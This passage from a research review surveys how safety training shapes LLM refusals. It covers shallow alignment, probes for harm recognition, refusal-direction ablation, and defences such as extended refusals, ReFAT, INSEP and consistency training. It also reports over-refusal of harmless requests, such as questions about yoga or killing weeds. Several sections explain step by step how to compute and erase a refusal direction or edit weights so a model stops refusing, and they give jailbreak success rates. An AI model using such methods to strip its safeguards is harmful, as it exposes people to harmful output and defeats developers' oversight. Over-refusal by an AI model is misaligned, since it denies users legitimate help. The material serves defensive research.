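Ma and colleagues also measured where in a reply training had changed the model. The divergence was spread across the positions of the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This curve is not comparable with the one from Qi, Panda and colleagues, because Ma and colleagues started from a chat model that had already had safety training. The curve is also weak evidence about what happens at the decision itself, because they measured it on ordinary replies that contained neither an assessment nor a decision, and marked where the decision usually falls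 in the model's own outputs.

Their interventions are more informative. When they supplied a decision to refuse, even the model without the extra training gave only safe replies, much as base models did after a refusal opening. When they supplied a decision to comply, that model became far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer. The extra training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. When they supplied a refusal followed by the beginning of a harmful reply, the protection faded gradually in Llama as the harmful text got longer, while in Qwen3 8B the training added little protection of this kind. The researchers describe the defence as "shallow by construction". It makes safety depend on a better-placed passage, but does not make the whole answer robust.

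Alignment can change more than the first words of an answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training models to reason about safety. After this training, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the answer on safety data and low on general data. High divergence shows that a model has changed, but not that the change protects it. Bach and colleagues achieved both divergence and protection in Llama 3.1 8B by penalising, during generation, tokens that the base model preferred. This kept the divergence between 6 and 10 along the answer and lowered the success rate of a four-token harmful start from 47.5% to 0.2%.

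### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that continues a harmful answer may still recognise it as harmful. The evidence above supports the claim that safety training with ordinary refusal data mainly changes what a model writes at the start of an answer, but Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that the model's recognition of harm is not itself shallow.

In a chat model's input, a special marker opens the assistant's turn. Researchers inserted this marker again partway through harmful and harmless answers, and trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal state at that point. The classifier distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, and it still worked 2,500 tokens into an answer. The two kinds of answer were much harder to separate using the internal state at the last word the model had written.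 A researcher who looked only at that state might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the harm.

The marker also worked without a classifier. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests. When the researchers inserted the marker and let the model continue, it refused between 79% and 94% of the time. This is evidence that the model can act on what it represents, which the classifier's accuracy alone does not prove, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The marker makes the middle of an answer resemble the beginning, where ordinary safety training applies. The result therefore supports both the view that refusal is concentrated early and the view that recognition of harm extends further into the answer.

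The ability to recognize harmful answers also lasts longer under fine-tuning than refusal does. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions, the classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens. After harmful fine-tuning, it caught about 90% with Gemma 2 and nearly all with Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that such a classifier, like other filters, cannot protect a downloaded model.

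It is less clear that safety data produces this recognition. In a distilled DeepSeek model that was already poorly aligned, inserting the marker restored refusals less reliably, yet the classifier still worked almost perfectly. Pretraining may teach a model to represent harm, while safety training may mainly connect that representation to refusal. Testing the classifier on base models would help settle this. If this explanation is right, how hard alignment is to remove depends less on how well a model recognises harm than on how many separate connections lead from recognition to refusal, and removing a refusal direction attacks one of those connections.

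## Whether refusal depends on a few internal directions, and whether varied data spreads it

As a language model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list in every layer. Harm classifiers use these activations as input, and refusal ablation alters them. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and recognising harm and refusing are both patterns in that space. If only a few directions connect the two patterns, an attacker can break that connection by erasing those directions, however many refusals the developer used in training.

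### Finding a direction and erasing it

The refusal direction is r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, where μ is the model's average state on each kind of request. Suppose each state had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r would be (4, 0), which lies entirely along the first number. Ablation removes the part of every state x that lies along r, replacing x with x − (x · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In this example, it would turn (6, 3) into (0, 3).

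*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found in each a single direction whose removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction increased refusals, even of harmless requests. One altered model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. An attacker can make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which takes no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

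One direction did not account for all refusal, though. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without standing instructions, but only 22.6% of the time with Meta's default instructions, which include safety guidelines. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed (74.8% and 79.2%). The Llama models must have kept some other mechanism for refusing. That mechanism gives little protection in a downloaded model, because whoever runs it can leave the instructions out.

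Safety also seems to be concentrated in a small share of the weights. Young cites Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that the parts critical to safety made up about 3% of a model's weights and 2.5% of its ranks, and were separate from the parts that make it useful.

### Dimensions, ranks and the cost of removal

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can produce output. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns has a rank of at most 4,000, and 2.5% of that is 100. The edit by Arditi and colleagues changes each weight matrix by a rank-one matrix. A rank-one edit to each matrix can therefore disable safety even when safety occupies a hundred ranks.

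The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The dimension of a representation is the number of directions along which a model's states vary when it refuses. The rank of a weight change is the number of directions in a weight matrix that an edit or a round of training affects. Both differ from the difficulty of removing refusal, which here means the smallest number of directions an attacker must erase before refusals stop. For example, refusals about fraud and refusals about poisons could point in different directions and still share a component. If the model needs that component to refuse, erasing it disables both.

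Counting the directions an attacker removes can also overestimate the dimension of refusal. Suppose refusal depends on only one direction, but each estimate of it has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the true one, and the errors in the estimates are unrelated. Erasing one estimate leaves 71% of the refusal signal and erasing five leaves 42%, so removing more directions works better even though refusal depends on just one.

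### One direction, a cone or eleven

In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction account. According to Young, they searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging, and found multi-dimensional "concept cones". A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. They also showed that perpendicular directions do not necessarily work independently, so the number of perpendicular directions may not equal the number of separate mechanisms.

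Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance in three models. Some concerned hate speech or crime, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. At a similarity of 0.5, erasing one direction leaves 87% of the length of the other, so on geometry alone one would expect most kinds of refusal to survive when another kind's direction is removed.

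Adding any of the directions, by contrast, increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model stated a policy or asked for missing details. The effects were similar partly because the model refused nearly everything at the strengths used in the main comparison, which left little room for the directions to differ.

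Erasing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, or that treated them as human. Joad and colleagues then estimated a single direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, and erasing it suppressed refusal broadly. Varied prompts can therefore help an attacker too, because averaging over them brings out what the different refusals have in common.

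Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter test in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if adding or erasing more directions improves control over it up to t directions, but improves it little beyond that. In Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, safety refusals needed only one dimension. Several different directions worked about equally well, which fits a cone but also shows that an attacker has more than one adequate target. When the researchers instead told the models to refuse every request, even harmless ones, five directions were not enough to control the behaviour.

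The results are more complicated for newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) introduces a method that estimates several refusal directions in seconds, where an earlier optimization method took hours. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen models after refusal directions are removed. The first column uses the ordinary difference of averages, and the others use Winninger's method.

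| Model | One, from averages | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was enough to disable most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 model but had little effect on the two largest. Size alone is a poor explanation, because Arditi and colleagues reached 78% with one direction in an older Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The Qwen3 models are newer and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and either difference could matter. Winninger also used a very simple rule to choose where in the model to intervene, so the figures for the 14B model may be low because the rule chose the wrong place.

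Removing up to ten random directions left the 8B model's refusals unchanged, so its gains were not just a result of general damage. But in the 1.7B model, removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%. The extra directions are hard to interpret. In the 8B model, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests, but adding the second soon produced nonsense, and the next two had no clear effect. The extra directions may be further parts of the refusal mechanism, or they may mostly correct errors in the estimate of the first.

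Some of the confusion arises because researchers define the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones. A well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Separating the two requires exceptions to this pattern, such as harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Young cites a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

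Experiments on models that do not refuse support this. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that even when training moved these models' internal states past a fixed probe, harm stayed linearly encoded, meaning that a weighted sum of a state's numbers could still separate harmful content from harmless. Ablation seems to leave much of a model's recognition of harm in place.

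### Why identical openings push training in one direction

A safety dataset can cover hundreds of subjects and still produce refusals that depend on one internal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation based on the first token of each refusal.

Just before an answer starts, the model has a final state h. Each possible token k has its own fixed vector wₖ, and the model scores the token by how well h lines up with wₖ. It then converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the training example starts with token r, the loss on that token is −log pᵣ, and its gradient with respect to h is

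g = −wᵣ + Σₖ pₖwₖ.

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the state towards the vector of the wanted opening and away from the average vector of the openings the model currently predicts. The first vector depends only on the opening, not on the subject of the request. If every refusal in the dataset starts with "I", then training pushes the state towards the vector for "I" whether the request is about fraud or poisons.

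Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values measure how far a set of vectors extends along each of its main directions. If all the vectors point the same way, only one singular value is above zero, so the stable rank is 1. If they extend equally along eight perpendicular directions, it is 8.

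To apply this to a safety dataset, we can build a table with a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Each refusal has only one first token, so the columns are perpendicular. The squared length of each column is the number of refusals that start with that token, and these counts are the squared singular values. They add up to N, the number of refusals, so the stable rank is N divided by the count of the most common first token, or 1 divided by that token's share of the refusals.

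| Openings of 80 refusals | Commonest opening | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 of 80 | 1 |
| Eight, equally common | 10 of 80 | 8 |
| One used for 70%, the other 24 all different | 56 of 80 | 1.4 |

The last dataset has 25 different openings, but its stable rank is close to that of a dataset with only one. Adding rare openings barely raises the stable rank while one opening dominates. 80,000 refusals with the same share of each opening would have the same stable rank as 80. In the lemma, an opening is a refusal's first token, not its first phrase. All the refusals that Gu and colleagues collected from Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I", so the stable rank of those openings is 1.

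This gives a simple prediction about safety data, but the training updates can have a different stable rank from the openings. The second term of the gradient depends on what the model would otherwise have said, which may also be repetitive. Suppose a model is certain to open every answer with "Sure", and its training data contain m equally common refusal openings. Every update then pushes the model away from "Sure". Leaving aside the token vectors, the stable rank of the errors is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1 for one opening, about 1.8 for eight, and below 2 however many openings the developer adds.

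The gradient at the final state is also only the starting point, because training changes the weights in every layer. Labunets proves that multiplying by a matrix can raise or lower the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the most the matrix stretches any direction divided by the least. If κ is 10, the stable rank could change a hundredfold, and these factors multiply across layers. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about a real model, so support for the explanation has to come from measurements.

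### Sixteen openings and forty chemistry questions

Labunets took the measurements on OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first experiment tested whether training on refusals moves the model along its refusal direction. Labunets made one tiny training step on a single example, recorded how the model's state changed, and restored the weights before the next example. Steps towards a refusal moved the middle-layer states along the refusal direction, while steps towards random English words or an ablated model's answers moved them the opposite way. For 60 prompts, the stable rank of the changes was between about 1 and 3, close to that of the refusal states.

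In another test, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful requests with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings, and calculated the gradients without training the model. More openings raised the gradients' stable rank. The increase soon levelled off in the last layer, which Labunets attributes to the model's own predictions staying the same, but the stable rank roughly doubled as the gradients passed back to the middle layer.

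In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common refusal openings. Because models can learn at different speeds, Labunets stopped training each version at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions, then erased a single refusal direction from it. The versions with more varied openings had refusal states of higher stable rank and lost less of their refusal. Unlike most of the fine-tuning studies, this test changed the variety of refusals while keeping the number of questions fixed.

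The experiment is small, however. It covers one model with about a billion weights, in English, and its 40 questions are harmless. The model had already had safety training, so the results concern a new refusal habit added to an old one. Training also stopped at 60%, so the new habit was only partly learned. When Labunets followed two versions for longer, ablation had the greatest effect within a narrow period of training, so a developer who trained to completion might see a different gap between varied and repetitive openings.

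Labunets did not test an attacker who removes several directions, which is the study's most important omission. If varied openings spread refusal evenly over eight directions, an attacker could try to erase all eight instead of just one, and eight is still only 0.4% of this model's 2,048 dimensions. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how well the attacker can estimate the extra directions and how much removing them damages the model. Wang and colleagues found that removing three or more directions made Qwen2.5 3B's answers less coherent. Winninger found that larger Qwen3 models mostly kept their general knowledge after losing five directions, though the 14B model got worse.

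Factors other than stable rank also affect how well ablation works. Labunets compared published checkpoints of the same model and found no working refusal direction before post-training, but one had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Ablation was considerably more effective after the later stages of post-training, even though the direction and the stable rank had hardly changed.

The theory of rebound by Huang, Chen and Dong also supports varied openings, though as a protection against fine-tuning. Varied refusals look like an easy improvement because they appear to help against two different attacks, but neither result suggests that they would withstand a determined attacker. Labunets considers them unlikely to be a complete defence.

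### Refusals that explain themselves

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole refusal, not just its opening. They suspected that ablation works because refusals are short and formulaic. Their training set paired 4,289 harmful requests with longer answers that give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

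| Model | Original | After ablation | Extended refusals | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

Ablation lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9 points in the retrained ones. This difference is much larger than the effect of adding safety examples in most of the fine-tuning experiments. But the retrained models also received 4,289 more safety examples, and the researchers did not train a control model on the same number of short refusals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the longer format.

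The scores may also overstate how often the ablated models refused. The judge classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and these models had learned to open with a neutral overview, so an answer that gave the overview and then trailed off could count as a refusal. For the smallest model, a second classifier gave a refusal rate of 89.3% instead of 96.7%. Ablation also did some general damage. About 11% of the retrained Llama model's answers were no longer coherent, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities. If so, that would help a defender, because an attacker who removed refusal would be left with a worse model.

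The paper attributes the resistance to the distance between the average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts, which ablation reduced less in the retrained models. Its figures do not support this well. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the original Llama model, which refused 20.7% of requests, and only 61 in the retrained one, which refused 92.7%. A model can evidently represent harmful and harmless prompts very differently and still answer both, as one would expect if recognising harm and refusing are separate.

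A simpler possibility is that training on extended refusals shifts the decision to refuse to later in the answer. Standard ablation estimates the refusal direction from the model's states just before the answer begins. At that point, an ordinary chat model is about to refuse, but a retrained model is about to describe the topic and refuses a few sentences later. The usual estimate might miss much of what produces the refusal. If so, an attacker who measured the model's states later in the answer might do better. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not try this, and they erased only one direction at a time.

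### Training against the attack

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the refusal direction in Mistral 7B during adversarial training against jailbreak prompts that an algorithm kept updating. At each checkpoint, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts. This direction was in a late layer for the first 100 steps but had moved to the first layer by step 250. The effective rank, another measure of how many directions a set of vectors spans, stayed near 1.24 throughout, so training moved the direction without spreading refusal over more directions.

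Moving the refusal direction to an early layer did not by itself make the model safer. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved it there, and sooner, yet jailbreaks still succeeded more than half the time. The adversarially trained model blocked every attack at first, but only because it refused everything. At step 50, it refused all the harmless prompts in one test and gave no useful answers in another. By step 500 it was more helpful, but attacks designed for that checkpoint succeeded 61.3% of the time.

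Two details limit what this experiment can show about ablation. First, Lan and colleagues calculated the effective rank from average differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Averaging removes the variation between individual prompts, which is what Labunets measured, so refusal could have spread out in a way the effective rank doesn't capture. Second, erasing the three leading directions at step 500 was not an ordinary refusal ablation, because it made the model refuse more. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%.

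In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that different jailbreaks all work by suppressing the refusal direction. Their method, ReFAT, removes this direction during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. According to Young, this lowered the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Young also cites a defence that removes the direction at random during training and cut attack success by about 95%. Defences against harmful fine-tuning did much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, ablation still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time with these defences, compared with 99% for the undefended model.

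Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal states during training to provoke bad behaviour. A forum post, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, reports that this method appears to encode refusal in a more distributed way than standard safety training does. However, a more distributed representation is not necessarily harder to remove.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained several defences on eight models and attacked them all the same way. The table shows harm scores after three attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

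| Defence | One direction removed | Several removed | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

On this model, ReFAT barely helped when the attack removed one direction and did worse than no defence when it removed several. This is very different from the result on Llama 3 8B. Brugere and colleagues used each defence's published default settings, which may not suit every model. Latent adversarial training gave some protection against single-direction removal but none against the automated search. Removing several directions from the undefended model did less harm than removing one, so removing more directions does not always make the attack stronger.

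INSEP, the researchers' own method, trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, while other training terms preserve its refusals and useful answers. It measures separation by dividing the squared difference between the two groups' averages along that direction by the sum of their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and each variance is 1, the result is 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 3.5 and 2.5 lowers it to 0.5. An attacker who then subtracts one average from the other finds little to remove.

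The harm score alone would have been misleading. The defence that hides the refusal direction behind aliases scored only 0.04 after single-direction removal, but just 54% of its answers were coherent. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined harm with measures of coherence, directness, over-refusal and general knowledge. Averaged over the eight models, this combined score was 0.80 for INSEP, 0.47 with no defence and 0.39 for ReFAT. The study did not test extended refusals. It also estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data and did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model, so INSEP's lead may be smaller in practice.

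Brugere and colleagues expect the protection to hold for an attacker's own prompts only if the training prompts are diverse enough to cover them. In their comparison of training sets, harmful requests pooled from three collections gave the best results. The basic pool had 1,627 requests, and paraphrases and translations extended it to 5,056. A set of 50,050 requests from a single collection did no better, although it was about thirty times the size of the basic pool. The sets differed in source as well as size, so the comparison does not prove that variety was the reason.

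## How volume and variety affect resistance to jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so resistance to it depends on how far safety training generalises beyond its own examples. More data is more likely to help against jailbreaks than against fine-tuning, because each new way of disguising a harmful request that is added to the training set becomes less reliable for attackers.

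In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form missing from its safety examples and answer it as if it were harmless. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction.

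More varied safety data should narrow mismatched generalisation, which is a gap in coverage. Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up will not resolve competing objectives, which come from the training objective itself. They also warn that the mismatch could widen as larger models understand more forms of request, unless safety training expands too. Their attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 worked on all 32 harmful prompts drawn from the developers' own testing. The developers had used such prompts to guide their safety training, so covering a request in its plain form did not protect the models when its form changed.

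### The first few hundred examples

Models need very little safety data to learn to refuse harmful requests made without a jailbreak prompt. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three general question-answering tests changed by less than a point.

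Even among plain requests, the form of the training examples mattered. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote harmful questions as instructions, so that a question about how to break into a house became an instruction to write a guide to breaking into one. Models trained on the original questions followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. This looks like a small-scale case of mismatched generalisation. If a change of grammar weakens refusals, a few hundred plain examples are unlikely to cover elaborately disguised requests, though the study did not test these.

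### Disguised requests and harmless lookalikes

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built a much larger dataset to cover such disguises. They collected tactics from jailbreaks that real users had written, then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time. The dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 examples of four types: plain harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Each disguised harmful request is paired with the same refusal as its plain version.

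They then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with the refusals taken out, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture contained 50,000 examples of each type. The first three columns below give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless jailbreak-style requests that the model refused.

| Safety data | Plain requests | WildJailbreak disguises | Human-written templates | Harmless requests refused |
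|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain examples almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the model still answered more than half of the disguised ones. Training on disguised examples protected well against disguised requests and less well against plain ones. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern. Volume cannot explain it, because a set that was simply larger should have done better on both tests.

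The full mixture's 1.7% attack success rate probably overstates the protection, because the researchers made the test disguises the same way as the training ones. With human-written jailbreak templates, the attack success rate was 14.0%.

Harmless examples seem to have made the model safer as well as more helpful. When the model was trained only on harmful examples, the jailbreak templates worked 36.7% of the time, more than twice as often as with the full mixture. A model trained only on harmful requests in jailbreak templates can learn to refuse anything written in a familiar jailbreak style, which would not help with an unfamiliar template. Harmless examples in the same style may force it to respond to what the user is asking for instead. A difference in the number of examples could also have contributed to the gap.

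### When volume mattered more than variety

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about variety. They worked with finished chat models, using Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. They made 61,830 prompts from 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics, disguising each request in up to 20 ways, and set some topics and attack styles aside for testing. For each model, they paired its unsafe answers to the training prompts with safe answers from another model, producing between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model for preference training.

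Attack success on the unseen topics and styles fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, although the smaller Qwen model improved steadily as the data grew. Model family affected the results more than size did. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-weight Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, and the researchers found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain this.

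They then limited the training data to between one and six broad topics, or between one and twelve attack styles, at several dataset sizes. Greater variety sometimes lowered attack success, but not significantly, and volume had a stronger effect. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues contrast this with work by Mazeika and colleagues (2024), who created HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models.

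The result is compatible with the WildJailbreak experiment. Jiang and colleagues used a base model and compared training data without disguised requests to data full of them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started from models that already had safety training from their developers, so a few more attack styles may have added little. Volume and variety were also not fully separate. When the training data has only one attack style, each extra example applies that style to another request, so a larger dataset also contains more varied requests.

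Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, tested whether training on one set of requests protects a model against others. They suspected that some newer models might do well on HarmBench because they had been trained on it, so they fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench and attacked them with 13 methods. Average attack success fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on a new set of requests with little overlap. Most of the benefit carried over to the new requests, though both tests used the same attack methods. The fine-tuned models still gave harmful answers to 32.1% of the HarmBench attacks, compared with 19.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

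Those averages may be wrong. The fine-tuned Mistral model's results on HarmBench are identical, for all 13 attacks, to the fine-tuned Qwen model's results on the new requests, probably because of a copying error. With both sets of results excluded, Qwen's average still fell by 20 points on HarmBench and Mistral's by 18 on the new requests, so training did help, but perhaps by less than the survey reports.

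The effect also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On HarmBench, fine-tuning lowered Qwen's failure rate from 87.5% to 6.0% against an attack that varies a stock of ready-made prompts. It lowered the rate only from 51% to 50% against an attack in which another language model keeps revising the request in response to refusals. Safety data can cover variations on a fixed set of prompts much more easily than the new prompts of an attacker who adapts.

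### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Consistency training is a way to cover disguises without writing a suitable answer to each one. It trains a model to treat a disguised request as it already treats the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried two forms of it. In the simpler form, the model answers the plain request, and fine-tuning makes the same answer more likely after the disguised version. The other form works on the model's internal states and minimizes

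‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²,

where h is the state of the model in training and h₀ is the state of the original model. The researchers averaged this over all layers and over the words with which both prompts end.

They used only requests that a model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns show attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, and the last two show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

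| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Consistency of answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistency of internal states | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

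With the consistency method, about a thousand examples were enough to make most of the jailbreaks fail, including some of kinds that the training had not covered. Ordinary preference training on pairs built from the same prompts worked just as well. On a small Gemma 3 model, 33.7% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded after consistency training, compared with 3.9% after fine-tuning on an older model's answers. A practical advantage of the consistency method is that a developer who changes the policy on what to refuse can use the model's new answers to plain requests as training data.

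Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used even fewer prompts. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain request and calculates how probable it finds each token of that answer. For token t, training reduces

δₜ = log p(yₜ | disguised) − log p₀(yₜ | plain),

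where p is the trained model's probability, p₀ is the frozen copy's, and both take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. Suppose the model opens with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 80%, while the frozen copy gives it 1%. Then δ is log 80, or about 4.4, and training pushes strongly against that opening. If both models find a token equally likely, δ is zero. Because the model generates new answers throughout training, it receives corrections for the mistakes it currently makes.

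The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests with disguised versions and tested them on 100 others. Attack success fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%. The simpler form of consistency training did about as well on this test, which used the same type of disguise as the training. In a harder test, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, and the defended models still resisted nearly 99% of the time. Similar attackers succeeded on 97% of requests against the undefended models. This is strong evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker, although an attacker with more training or a different method might do better.

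Comparing these small numbers of prompts with WildJailbreak's tens of thousands is misleading, because consistency training extends refusals the model already has and does not have to teach it which requests are harmful. Irpan and colleagues point out that a model that behaves badly on plain requests would learn to behave badly consistently. The 100 prompts therefore build on all the safety data the developer used earlier, whereas Jiang and colleagues started from a base model.

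### The cost in harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that 2,000 safety examples made LLaMA 7B respond with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing weeds. After consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.1% of harmless jailbreak-style requests, down from 98.1%. Irpan and colleagues had left out training examples that teach a model to answer such requests, and they expect that adding some would help.

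Models differ greatly in how much refusal data they can be trained on before they refuse too many harmless requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that their larger Llama model, the safest of the four, refused more than 20% of harmless requests after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. When they extended the data to 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of a broad set of harmless requests and 70% of a harder set. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they may have included some answers that opened with an apology and then helped.

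The number of refusals in the training data does not by itself determine how often a model refuses harmless requests. The full WildJailbreak mixture had 100,000 harmful requests, fifty times as many as the largest set that Bianchi and colleagues used, and they made up a larger share of the training data (20% against 9%). Yet the resulting model refused only 8.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, compared with 8.4% for the model without safety data. The most likely reason is that the mixture had as many harmless examples as harmful ones.

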